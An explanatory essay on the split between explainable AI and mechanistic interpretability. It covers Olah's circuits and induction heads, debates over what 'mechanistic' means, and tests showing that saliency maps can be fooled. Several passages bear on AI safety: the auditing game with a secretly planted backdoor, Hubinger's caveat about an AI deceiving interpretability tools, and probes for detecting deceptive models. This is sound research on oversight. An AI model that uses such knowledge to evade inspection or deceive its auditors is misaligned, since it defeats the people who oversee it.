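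The first is auditing, in which developers would examine what an AI system had learned before releasing it. If it had learned to pursue a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they could discard it and try again. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example to make it classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Explanations of individual classifications would be little help, because the auditor would first have to come across an image containing both a dog and a cat. Hubinger adds the condition that the AI must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

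Olah also hoped that developers would start designing networks deliberately instead of trying many techniques and keeping whichever scored well. He compared the current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built this way may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when the analysis is missing.

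The third use is to give a network feedback during training on how it reaches its answers, as a teacher does by asking pupils to show their work. Feedback on outputs cannot correct a flaw that does not appear in them. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already pointed out that training on a network's workings may produce a network whose workings only look right in the interface.

The last use is what Olah's team called microscope AI. Developers would train a network to make predictions, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves, without letting the system act in the world. Applied to Google Translate, this would give users access to everything the network has learned about languages, not just its translations. Olah agreed that such systems would probably lose out to AI agents that act on their own, so he put most of his hope in the other three uses. Daniel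 Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, suggested the game of Go as a test. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from the programs' moves, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside them.

An explanation meant to win a user's trust would not serve any of these purposes. An auditor needs a method that can lower trust in a system when that trust is too high.

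The scope is different too. In his talk, Olah said he most wants safety research to produce a statement of the form "in every situation the model could be in, it will never deliberately do X". Explanations of individual decisions cannot add up to such a statement, because nobody can check every input. His best guess was that researchers would have to show that the network contains no features that could take part in deliberately doing X. He called this a wild ambition and said the field was nowhere near it. Superposition is a particular obstacle, because a very rarely active feature could lie in a direction that nobody has examined.

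Hubinger's post also reports Olah's prediction that networks would become easier to understand as they improved, at least until they reached roughly human performance, because better networks seemed to have clearer concepts. His example was GoogLeNet, which is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Filan found this weak evidence. He also doubted that the approach would scale, since the Circuits work had involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand. The move to language models gave Filan's doubts some support. By 2023, Olah was reporting much more superposition in language models than in vision networks, and he suggested that this is because language models have to represent many more concepts, most of them very rare. This does not refute Olah's prediction, because the two kinds of network differ in more than strength, but it does mean that the networks that most worried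 safety researchers were harder to interpret than GoogLeNet.

### From photographs to language models

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) published the team's first report after moving to Anthropic, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They justified the work on safety grounds, noting that people still discover unexpected abilities, including harmful ones, in large language models years after the models are trained. They hoped reverse engineering would help explain known problems and perhaps anticipate problems in models that did not yet exist.

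A transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and most other language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, and every layer then adds its results to that vector. Some layers consist of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of proportions that determines how much information it takes from each position in the text so far.

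Elhage and colleagues began with very small transformers made only of attention layers. For a model with one layer, they rewrote the whole computation as a sum:

T = Id ⊗ W<sub>U</sub>W<sub>E</sub> + Σ<sub>h</sub> A<sup>h</sup> ⊗ (W<sub>U</sub>W<sub>OV</sub><sup>h</sup>W<sub>E</sub>)

The matrix W<sub>E</sub> turns a token into a vector, and W<sub>U</sub> turns a vector into a score for every possible next token. The left side of the ⊗ sign describes what happens between positions in the text, and the right side describes what happens at each position. In the first term, Id means that no information moves between positions, so this part of the model can only predict the next token from the current one. For example, it can represent that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

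Every attention head *h* adds another term. A<sup>h</sup> is the head's attention pattern, and the product in brackets is a table that gives the effect of each token the head attends to on the score of each possible next token. The pattern comes from a second table:

A<sup>h</sup> = softmax(t<sup>T</sup> · W<sub>E</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>QK</sub><sup>h</sup>W<sub>E</sub> · t)

Here *t* is the text, and the product in the middle has one entry for each pair of tokens, which shows how strongly the head attends from one to the other. Softmax converts these strengths into proportions. A researcher who reads both tables could find, for example, that a head attends from "the" back to an earlier "ship" and then makes "captain" more likely.

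In these models, Olah's argument works without its doubtful assumption, because researchers don't have to divide the activations into features. Once the attention patterns are fixed, every remaining step is a matrix multiplication, so they can multiply the steps together and describe the model entirely in terms of tokens, which people already understand.

However, Elhage and colleagues got this result by leaving out the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention layers in a full-sized transformer. They had made much less progress in understanding those layers and called this a major weakness of their work. They also studied models with at most two attention layers, while GPT-3 has 96 layers of each kind.

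The team's most interesting discovery was the induction head, which they found in the two-layer models. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Quimby", and "Mrs" appears again a few sentences later. A head in the first layer has already copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Quimby" carries the information that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer attends to positions that follow an earlier "Mrs", finds "Quimby" and raises the probability that "Quimby" comes next. This takes two layers because the second head needs the first head's output. It works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so the model has learned a procedure and not just memorised common phrases.

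Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that this mechanism explains most in-context learning, the ability of language models to make better predictions as they see more of a text. They measured this ability by subtracting a model's average prediction error at the 50th token from its error at the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times.

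In every model with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the in-context learning also appeared. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Besides copying, some of the heads completed patterns that were only similar to earlier text.

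Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They rated it strong and causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large ones, where something else that developed at the same time might have been responsible. They also changed their method because reading the weights of large models was too complicated. Instead, they defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated random sequence of tokens. They compared their approach to that of a neuroscientist who observes a brain as it develops and studies patients with injuries. This is a reasonable way to study a large model, but it differs considerably from reading a compiled program.

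Later research has strengthened parts of this account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three language models on an artificial prediction task. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance, so it must have had some other way to do part of the task. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weights behind the induction head. They proved that, for a modified transformer on a minimal task, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's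 appearance.

Even a complete account of induction heads explains only part of a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full explanation of how a model continues a sequence like ABABA would also have to cover how it recognises the repeating pattern and how it arrives at "B" after attending to the earlier tokens.

Later in 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs a complete task. The task was to find the indirect object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the paper for the sense "circuit" came to have in language models, which is a group of components that closely reproduces the full model's performance on one narrow task. Researchers can check a circuit by comparing its answers with the model's, but the claim covers only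 that task.

### What counts as understanding

An explainable AI researcher could object that none of this work defines "understanding". Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted tests that involve real people and real tasks. By their standard, the claim that researchers understand the car detector is unclear until someone specifies who needs to understand it, what they will do with the knowledge, and what would count as failure.

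Olah and colleagues accepted much of the diagnosis. They wrote that interpretability had no agreed objects of study, methods or standards, and they quoted Ian Goodfellow's doubt that the field even had "the right definitions". They proposed a remedy besides user studies, which was to study a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. If the prediction fails, the claim was wrong, even if people found it helpful.

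The philosopher's question of what makes such an account faithful also came up in the discussion of Hubinger's post. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked whether a readable version of a network must give identical outputs or only capture the important elements. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, proposed a working definition in which the readable version should be able to replace the original without any loss of accuracy. He added that the team had no interest in readable approximations, which LIME and similar methods produce.

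Goh's test needs no human judges, but it can miss rare failures that matter for safety. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, a readable version that left out the misbehaviour would be almost as accurate, so it would pass and the auditor would never learn about the flaw. Predicting the effects of edits avoids this problem only for circuits that somebody has studied. Olah and colleagues admitted that claims about circuits are much smaller than claims about a whole network's behaviour, but they hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break the larger claims down into smaller ones.

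The auditing game is a more direct answer to the objection, on Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms. It has a user (the auditor) and a task (finding the alteration), and failure is easy to recognise. Hubinger's post describes the game but gives no results, and Filan asked in his review how often the auditors had succeeded.

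## The third view: one field divided by social habit

The third view holds that many of the people involved did not disagree about what an explanation is for, although the explainable AI view and the safety view both attribute the split to that disagreement. After 2021, safety researchers and NLP researchers looked inside the same language models with similar tools, and they were separated by whom they knew and whose papers they had read. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote on social media in 2024 that he still did not fully understand the difference between "mechanistic" and other interpretability, which seemed to him "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

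Saphra and Wiegreffe, who cite his post, make the fullest case for this view. They are also participants in the dispute they recount. Both come from NLP interpretability, and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the papers in that community's 2019 argument over attention maps. But they discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda, and they give the newcomers more credit than a partisan would.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

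Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms among a model's intermediate activations. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). Recording a model's answers to test questions doesn't qualify, because the researcher never looks at the activations. Showing that a neuron's activity correlates with some property of the input doesn't qualify either.

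The broad technical sense does not require causality and covers any description of a model's weights or activations. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as the community's work if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the wider AI alignment community. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

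Three papers show how far these meanings diverge. The first is the 2022 study of induction heads by Olsson and colleagues. The second, also from 2022, introduced ROME, a method for editing a fact that a language model has learned, such as which city a landmark is in. Meng and colleagues used activation patching to find where the model stores the fact, then changed the weights there. In the third, from 2017, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues trained probes on the activations of translation models to see what the models had learned about word forms.

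| Is it mechanistic? | Induction heads | ROME | Probes for word forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical sense | Yes, at least in small models | Yes | No |
| Broad technical sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural sense | Yes | No | No |
| Broad cultural sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two broad senses give the same result for each of the three papers, but they would give different results for LIME. LIME treats the model as a black box, so only the broad cultural sense includes it.

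The most revealing case is ROME, which Nanda's 2022 guide classed as non-mechanistic even though it classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited that technique to the ROME paper. A purely technical definition would not easily produce that result. The ROME paper had to locate a fact in the model before editing it, so the classification is hard to justify by calling ROME a tool for editing models and not for understanding them.

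Some researchers have proposed a stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this definition would exclude most of the mechanistic community's own early work.

### New in computer vision, familiar in language

Their historical claim explains how a technical word came to name a group of people. In 2020, machine learning mostly meant computer vision. Saphra had checked that year's papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that more than three times as many cited CVPR, the main vision conference, as cited any Association for Computational Linguistics conference. Machine-learning researchers tended to regard language as an application. Interpretability research in vision mostly produced saliency maps, so Olah's proposal to read algorithms from the weights was a departure, and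 Saphra and Wiegreffe call it "crucial and novel" within vision.

From 2016, language researchers published studies of what neural networks learn about grammar, such as whether a network retains the information that a subject is plural until it reaches the verb. They began with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time, and moved to transformers when these became standard. They occasionally used saliency maps, but they mostly studied what went on inside the model.

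Some of this work started from word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a vector. The direction from one word's vector to another's can stand for a relation between the words. Critics soon noticed that many properties of these vectors had little to do with how a model behaved, and that a word's frequency could influence its vector more than the word's meaning did.

By 2019, other researchers had found correlational and causal evidence that some attention heads in transformers follow grammatical relations. That same year, several papers disputed whether attention patterns explain a model's decisions at all. Researchers had a similar argument about single neurons. Some linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax or bias, and many checked the link by intervening on the neuron. Others replied that nobody could reduce a large model to the sum of its neurons, partly because so many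 neurons are polysemantic.

Probing may have the most instructive history. In 2018, researchers noticed that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's accuracy could reflect what the probe itself had learned. Others responded by using control tasks and simpler probes, and later by removing the probed information from the model to see whether its behaviour changed. By the time the Circuits team began studying language models in 2021, NLP researchers had been arguing for several years about correlation and causation, and about whether to look for simple features or complicated subnetworks.

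In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, the newcomers then repeated many earlier debates, often without knowing about them. Several popular guides to mechanistic interpretability begin their history of research on language models in 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know that the other community existed while it was posting its results on forums. When the two groups met at academic conferences, the NLP researchers were annoyed. In 2023, Belinkov welcomed a paper on controlling language models through their internal representations, but complained that it ignored about five years of research on the subject.

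The newcomers also brought new results. Before 2021, researchers had mostly described what single attention heads do, whereas the work on induction heads explained how two heads in different layers cooperate. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this excited NLP researchers too. They claim it extended an existing programme, as a good paper from inside the NLP community would have.

This history is persuasive, but it covers only part of the split. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare mechanistic interpretability with NLP interpretability, and hardly any of the NLP work they describe was for loan applicants, doctors or regulators. The XAI researchers who followed Miller had a different question, however much probes and circuits overlap. Saphra and Wiegreffe also accept that the idea was new in vision, where the split began.

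### Critics from the safety side

Similar complaints came from people who shared the safety community's concerns. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works on what they call inner interpretability, meaning methods that explain a network's internal parts. They want this research to improve safety without making AI more capable. The third author, Stephen Casper, was a doctoral student at MIT, supervised by the fourth, Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

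Räuker and colleagues sort the methods by the part of the network that each one explains: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Circuits therefore appear alongside academic research on pruning and modularity, while concept vectors and probes share a category with work on attention. The classification doesn't depend on who did the research or why. The survey leaves out saliency maps and other attributions to inputs, though Räuker and colleagues stress that they don't consider these less valuable. For them, the important boundary is between studying a network's internals and studying its inputs and outputs, and both communities have worked on the internals.

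They called the field's status quo "largely unproductive" because it had given engineers few tools that could compete in real applications. They said researchers often present hypotheses as conclusions. For example, a person who looks at a feature visualization and says "this looks like a dog" has a guess about what the neuron does, and still has to test it. They also described cherry-picking as pervasive, and asked researchers to explain neurons and tasks chosen at random or by an adversary instead of ones that happened to be easy. They said many of the successes in research on circuits came from toy models and took intensive work by experts.

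These charges apply to the whole field, and Räuker and colleagues support them partly with criticisms that XAI researchers had made of their own methods. They also describe mechanistic interpretability as an ambitious but potentially very valuable goal that could let people predict how a model would behave in new circumstances. They think methods for studying a model's internals are especially well suited to detecting deception. They propose a benchmark that would measure how well a tool helps a person find flaws that an adversary has planted in a network, which is close to the auditing game that Olah's team played.

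Casper was more specific in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts published under his name alone in early 2023. He too wrote as an insider. Filan (2023), who interviewed him that May, had worked with him when Casper was an intern at Berkeley. In the last post, Casper thanked the safety community for inspiration and collaboration.

One of Casper's criticisms, in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, was that safety researchers were isolated and had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research. For instance, they had studied superposition with little reference to older work on disentanglement, the attempt to give each neuron a single meaning. One reader who commented on the post agreed and had seen the same habit in safety research on how AI systems could learn human values. Another saw nothing necessarily wrong with two groups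 working on one idea under different names. Casper replied that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally.

He also accused mechanistic research of four faults:

- **Cherry-picked results.** The images that introduce *Feature Visualization* are much clearer than typical ones from OpenAI's own public collection. In a 2020 experiment, people predicted a neuron's responses better from real photographs than from synthetic images.
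- **Toy problems.** The papers did not explain why they had chosen their tasks, most of which a person could solve with a short program. Nobody needs a neural network for such a task, so success on it says little about networks that do things people can't program.
- **Dependence on experts.** People had to come up with each hypothesis about a mechanism by hand, which may never work for large models.
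- **Little practical use.** The work had not produced competitive tools for finding or fixing problems in real systems.

Casper also called this research valuable and foundational to his own thinking. He judged the study of curve detectors, and a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small network, thorough enough to leave little doubt about how the networks worked. He praised Kevin Wang and colleagues for testing their GPT-2 circuit by disabling parts of it. He wanted exploratory research to continue, but not to make up most of the community's work.

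Casper's charge of isolation directly supports the third view. The four faults support it less directly, because Räuker and colleagues had found most of them throughout interpretability research. If the newcomers had brought stricter standards, their papers would probably have stood out, but in his judgement only a few did.

### What Nanda's answer concedes

Nanda addressed the question in his 2022 guide, before Casper's posts or Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from the rest of the field because of its culture, research taste and epistemics (roughly, its standards of evidence).

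Critics can read this as an admission, since they say culture divided the field. But research taste and standards of evidence are also intellectual matters. Two groups can use the same probe and still disagree about which questions are worth asking with it, or how much proof a claim needs. The evidence that their standards differed is the weak point. NLP researchers had control tasks for probes by 2019 and began intervening on neurons at about the same time, so a demand for causal proof distinguished the safety-motivated newcomers from much of the work on saliency maps but not from NLP research.

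Nanda's career shows how a separate culture could form. By February 2023, he had graduated from Cambridge, done several research internships and worked on Olah's team at Anthropic, and he was working independently and producing teaching material for newcomers (Filan, 2023). People who learned the subject from that material would also learn its judgments about which work was worthwhile. Saphra and Wiegreffe name a training programme, MATS, as another important way in for people from outside machine learning.

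They also write that the mechanistic community is responsible for interpretability's new popularity, and that nobody should take for granted the energy and opportunities it brought, including money for students and grants. In their view the two groups share curiosity and a sense of social responsibility, and would gain from working together. The new popularity and money also help explain why NLP researchers began to adopt the "mechanistic" label, since it could attract students and funders even if the research stayed the same.

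### A different strategy with the same tools

The best argument against the third view comes from philosophy of science. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) accept that the two sides share many methods, but argue that the difference lies in how researchers use them.

Kästner and Crook say that most XAI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop a range of methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match a method to each situation. LIME can help someone choose between two classifiers, and a counterfactual explanation can tell a loan applicant what to change. Kästner and Crook regard these as successes, but they object that even a great many such answers don't add up to an account of how the system works.

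Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map can highlight the label, but it does not show why the label affects the result more than the fruit does. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can explain the mistake and predict similar ones. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect the mistake.

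As an alternative, Kästner and Crook recommend the approach that Olah and colleagues borrowed from biology. Researchers break a behaviour down into smaller functions, work out which part of the network performs each one, and then try to rebuild the mechanism. At each stage they use several methods and check the results against one another. Kästner and Crook's main example is the work on curve detectors. The researchers studied a circuit of about 50,000 weights across five layers, and began by sorting its neurons into families using feature visualization. They also considered whether the neurons recognised particular curved objects instead of curves in general. Tests with artificial images counted against this, because the neurons responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shape was filled in. Kästner and Crook also regard the researchers' hand-built copy of the circuit as a severe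 test of the explanation.

Bereska and Gavves (2024) make a similar distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. They compare older interpretability methods to behaviourism, which treated the mind as a black box and studied only behaviour, and define the aim of mechanistic interpretability as a complete specification of a network's computation.

Kästner and Crook argue that the difference lies in strategy. If so, the long list of shared methods, which looks like the strongest evidence for the third view, does not show that the two groups are doing the same research. The difference in strategy also explains why the mechanistic approach takes far more time and labour than applying a ready-made method, as Kästner and Crook acknowledge.

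Still, the strategy does not match the social boundary. Kästner and Crook name academics such as David Bau and Atticus Geiger among those already using it, and they urge XAI researchers in general to adopt it. Their detailed case comes from vision, where Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new. Kästner and Crook contrast it with LIME, counterfactuals and similar XAI methods. That contrast fits NLP interpretability badly, since the probing researchers spent years checking one method against another and revising their conclusions. Kästner and Crook therefore give a good reason to separate reverse engineering from explanations for users, but a much weaker one to separate it from NLP interpretability research.

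### How the word widened by 2026

The community's leaders kept the original definition for some years. In a July 2024 talk for newcomers, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) still described the job as reverse-engineering the algorithms that models learn. Others had already begun to add qualifiers. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate held when sparse autoencoders were new, a sceptic specified that their doubts were about "bottom-up or substantial reverse engineering".

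In 2025, the author lists began to mix. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has both Nanda and Casper as co-authors, as well as Martin Wattenberg, whom Olah had thanked in 2018. A few months later, Belinkov and Wiegreffe helped create *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods with four tasks and five models. *MIB* rewards methods that recover causal pathways or causal variables in a model, so it comes close to the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". It also addresses the need Räuker and colleagues had identified for agreed ways to tell whether a new method is an improvement.

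Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, classify mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI and note that researchers now often count probing as mechanistic, although it is older than the label. Searching Web of Science for 2024, they found 960 works on "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". They warn that such searches miss forum posts and papers by researchers who do related work without knowing the name.

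Nanda's position also changed. By 2025 he was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and he told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress with current models. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, began its list of the main concepts of mechanistic interpretability with linear probes.

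By then, researchers were using the term "mechanistic interpretability" for almost any technique that looks at a model's weights or activations to understand or predict its behaviour. This is Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense, and it includes Belinkov's 2017 probes. People now call the original aim "ambitious mechanistic interpretability". The need for a new name counts against the strongest version of the third view, because it means the founders had an aim that probing researchers did not share. The broader usage also makes older texts easy to misread. A safety researcher who wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability could expose a deceptive model was probably talking about reverse engineering the model, but a reader in 2026 may think the claim is about probes.

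## Did attribution methods fail?

In 2017 and 2018, several teams showed that a saliency map can stay almost the same when the network changes completely, and that it can also change without any change to the network. The three views of the split lead to different readings of these results. If saliency maps were beyond repair, researchers who wanted to know what a network computes had good reason to study its neurons and weights instead. If better tests could separate sound maps from unsound ones, improving the maps made more sense. If social habit divided a single field, we would expect many of the critics to have worked on attribution themselves.

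### How the methods score a pixel

The simplest map is the gradient of the network's score S for a class with respect to the pixels of the image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient can miss evidence that has already had its full effect. Suppose a score equals its input as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. If the input is 2, a small change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is 0 even though the whole score comes from this input.

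Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying matching entries. In a linear model, this gives exactly what each input adds to the output.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the real one:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

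In the example with the flat score, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the input gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline.

Guided backpropagation alters the calculation itself. A computer works out the gradient backwards, from the output to the pixels, and ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal R at every neuron that did not fire. The guided version also blocks the signal wherever it is negative:

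R<sup>l</sup> = 1[f<sup>l</sup> > 0] · 1[R<sup>l+1</sup> > 0] · R<sup>l+1</sup>

Here f<sup>l</sup> is the neuron's activation, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps.

GradCAM works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages each channel's gradient over the whole image, weights the channel's activations by that average, sums the results across channels and keeps the positive values. The resulting map is coarse, so Guided GradCAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

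### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In their first test, they reset the weights to random values one block of layers at a time, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. In separate runs, they randomized a single layer and left the others unchanged. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

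For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks on the result. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, it cannot be explaining how images relate to labels. In their example, CT scans are given randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same after this change did not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

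Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with four measures. Two were versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. One version kept the signs of the scores, and the other used absolute values, which treat strong evidence for a class the same as strong evidence against it. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. All four measures averaged close to 0 when they were used to compare random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs, so a high value indicated more similarity than chance would produce.

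The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test on every network, because their maps did not change no matter how many layers had random weights. In the most worrying example, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for a copy with completely random weights. In the test with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

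Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when only absolute values were compared. But with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so pixels that had counted for the class were now as likely to count against it. Someone who judged such a map only by eye could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

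Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that outlines objects without a trained model, and found them strikingly similar. They traced part of the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network that slides one small filter over an image, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring neurons fire. Across a plain patch of sky, the firing pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. The pattern changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random.

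### A model with two inputs

The linear model f = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, with input x = (10, 1), is enough to show how an attribution map can look the same while its signs change.

| | Trained weights (1, −2) | Random weights (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | −19 |
| Gradient | (1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (10, −2) | (−20, 1) |

When scores are ranked by absolute value, the gradient ranks the second input highest for the trained model and lowest for the random one, so comparing the rankings would show that the model had changed. Gradient times input ranks the first input highest for both models, because 10 is so much larger than 1 that the weights hardly affect the ranking. If the inputs were pixels and the map showed only absolute values, the same pixel would be brightest in both maps. But both signs flip between the two models, and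 a correlation that accounts for signs would detect the change.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input here. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value for a linear model, which must be a slip, since the scores would then no longer add up to the output.)

They found the same effect in images when they multiplied a picture by random numbers instead of a gradient, because the picture's structure dominated the product. The effect is especially strong on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the background pixels are zero. Those pixels get a score of zero whatever the network has learned, so the digit stands out.

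### When the map changes and the model does not

The earlier fragility experiments looked for the opposite failure. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network with the same weights. The only difference was the bias, a constant that each neuron in the first layer adds to its sum, which they adjusted to cancel the shift *m*:

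b<sub>2</sub> = b<sub>1</sub> − w<sup>T</sup>m

The two networks therefore gave the same output for every digit, and both were 98.3% accurate. Gradients and guided backpropagation produced the same maps for both networks, but gradient times input produced different ones.

The two-input model shows why. Subtracting 10 from both inputs turns (10, 1) into (0, −9). With weights (1, −2) and a bias of −10, the output is still 8, but gradient times input changes from (10, −2) to (0, 18), so the first input goes from most important to irrelevant.

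The integrated gradients map stayed the same when the baseline was a black image, which shifts with the inputs, but changed when the baseline was all zeros, which doesn't shift. Kindermans and colleagues then added a chequered pattern to every image instead of a single number, and the map changed with the black baseline too. They also calculated a shift that made a cat appear in the map from gradient times input. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible, and several methods then showed a cat as the explanation for why the network recognised a digit. These included integrated gradients with either baseline and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it at each neuron according to what each input contributed. Only PatternAttribution, which several members of the team had developed, gave the same map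 as before.

A cat in an attribution map of a digit is an obvious error, but an engineer who chose a different range for the pixel values could get a misleading map without noticing. Kindermans and colleagues worried most about sound and language, where people cannot easily check the map by eye. Scaling the data consistently before computing the map removes the effect of a simple shift, but not of every possible transformation.

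The two kinds of test also disagree about which methods are sound.

| Method | After the weights become random | After a constant shift that the model cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes, as it should | Map stays the same, as it should |
| Gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Depends on the baseline |
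| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map stays the same, as it should |

Guided backpropagation does well in the last column partly because its maps are so hard to change at all.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the photograph rather than the network. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. An algorithm altered each photograph in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the attribution map most, and kept only versions that the network still classified the same way.

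Even after random changes of this size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. Deliberate attacks were far more effective, although integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. In one photograph of a trailer truck, an attack moved the most important region of the map from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". A doctor who used such a map to choose where to take a biopsy could be led to the wrong place.

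According to Ghorbani and colleagues, the maps differed because the network's sensitivity really is different at two almost identical images. The gradient measures that sensitivity at one particular image, and it did so correctly both before and after the change. A better attribution formula would not necessarily help, since a viewer may learn very little about one photograph from a perfectly faithful map of another. Olah later pointed to a similar limitation of saliency maps when he argued for reading the weights.

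### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

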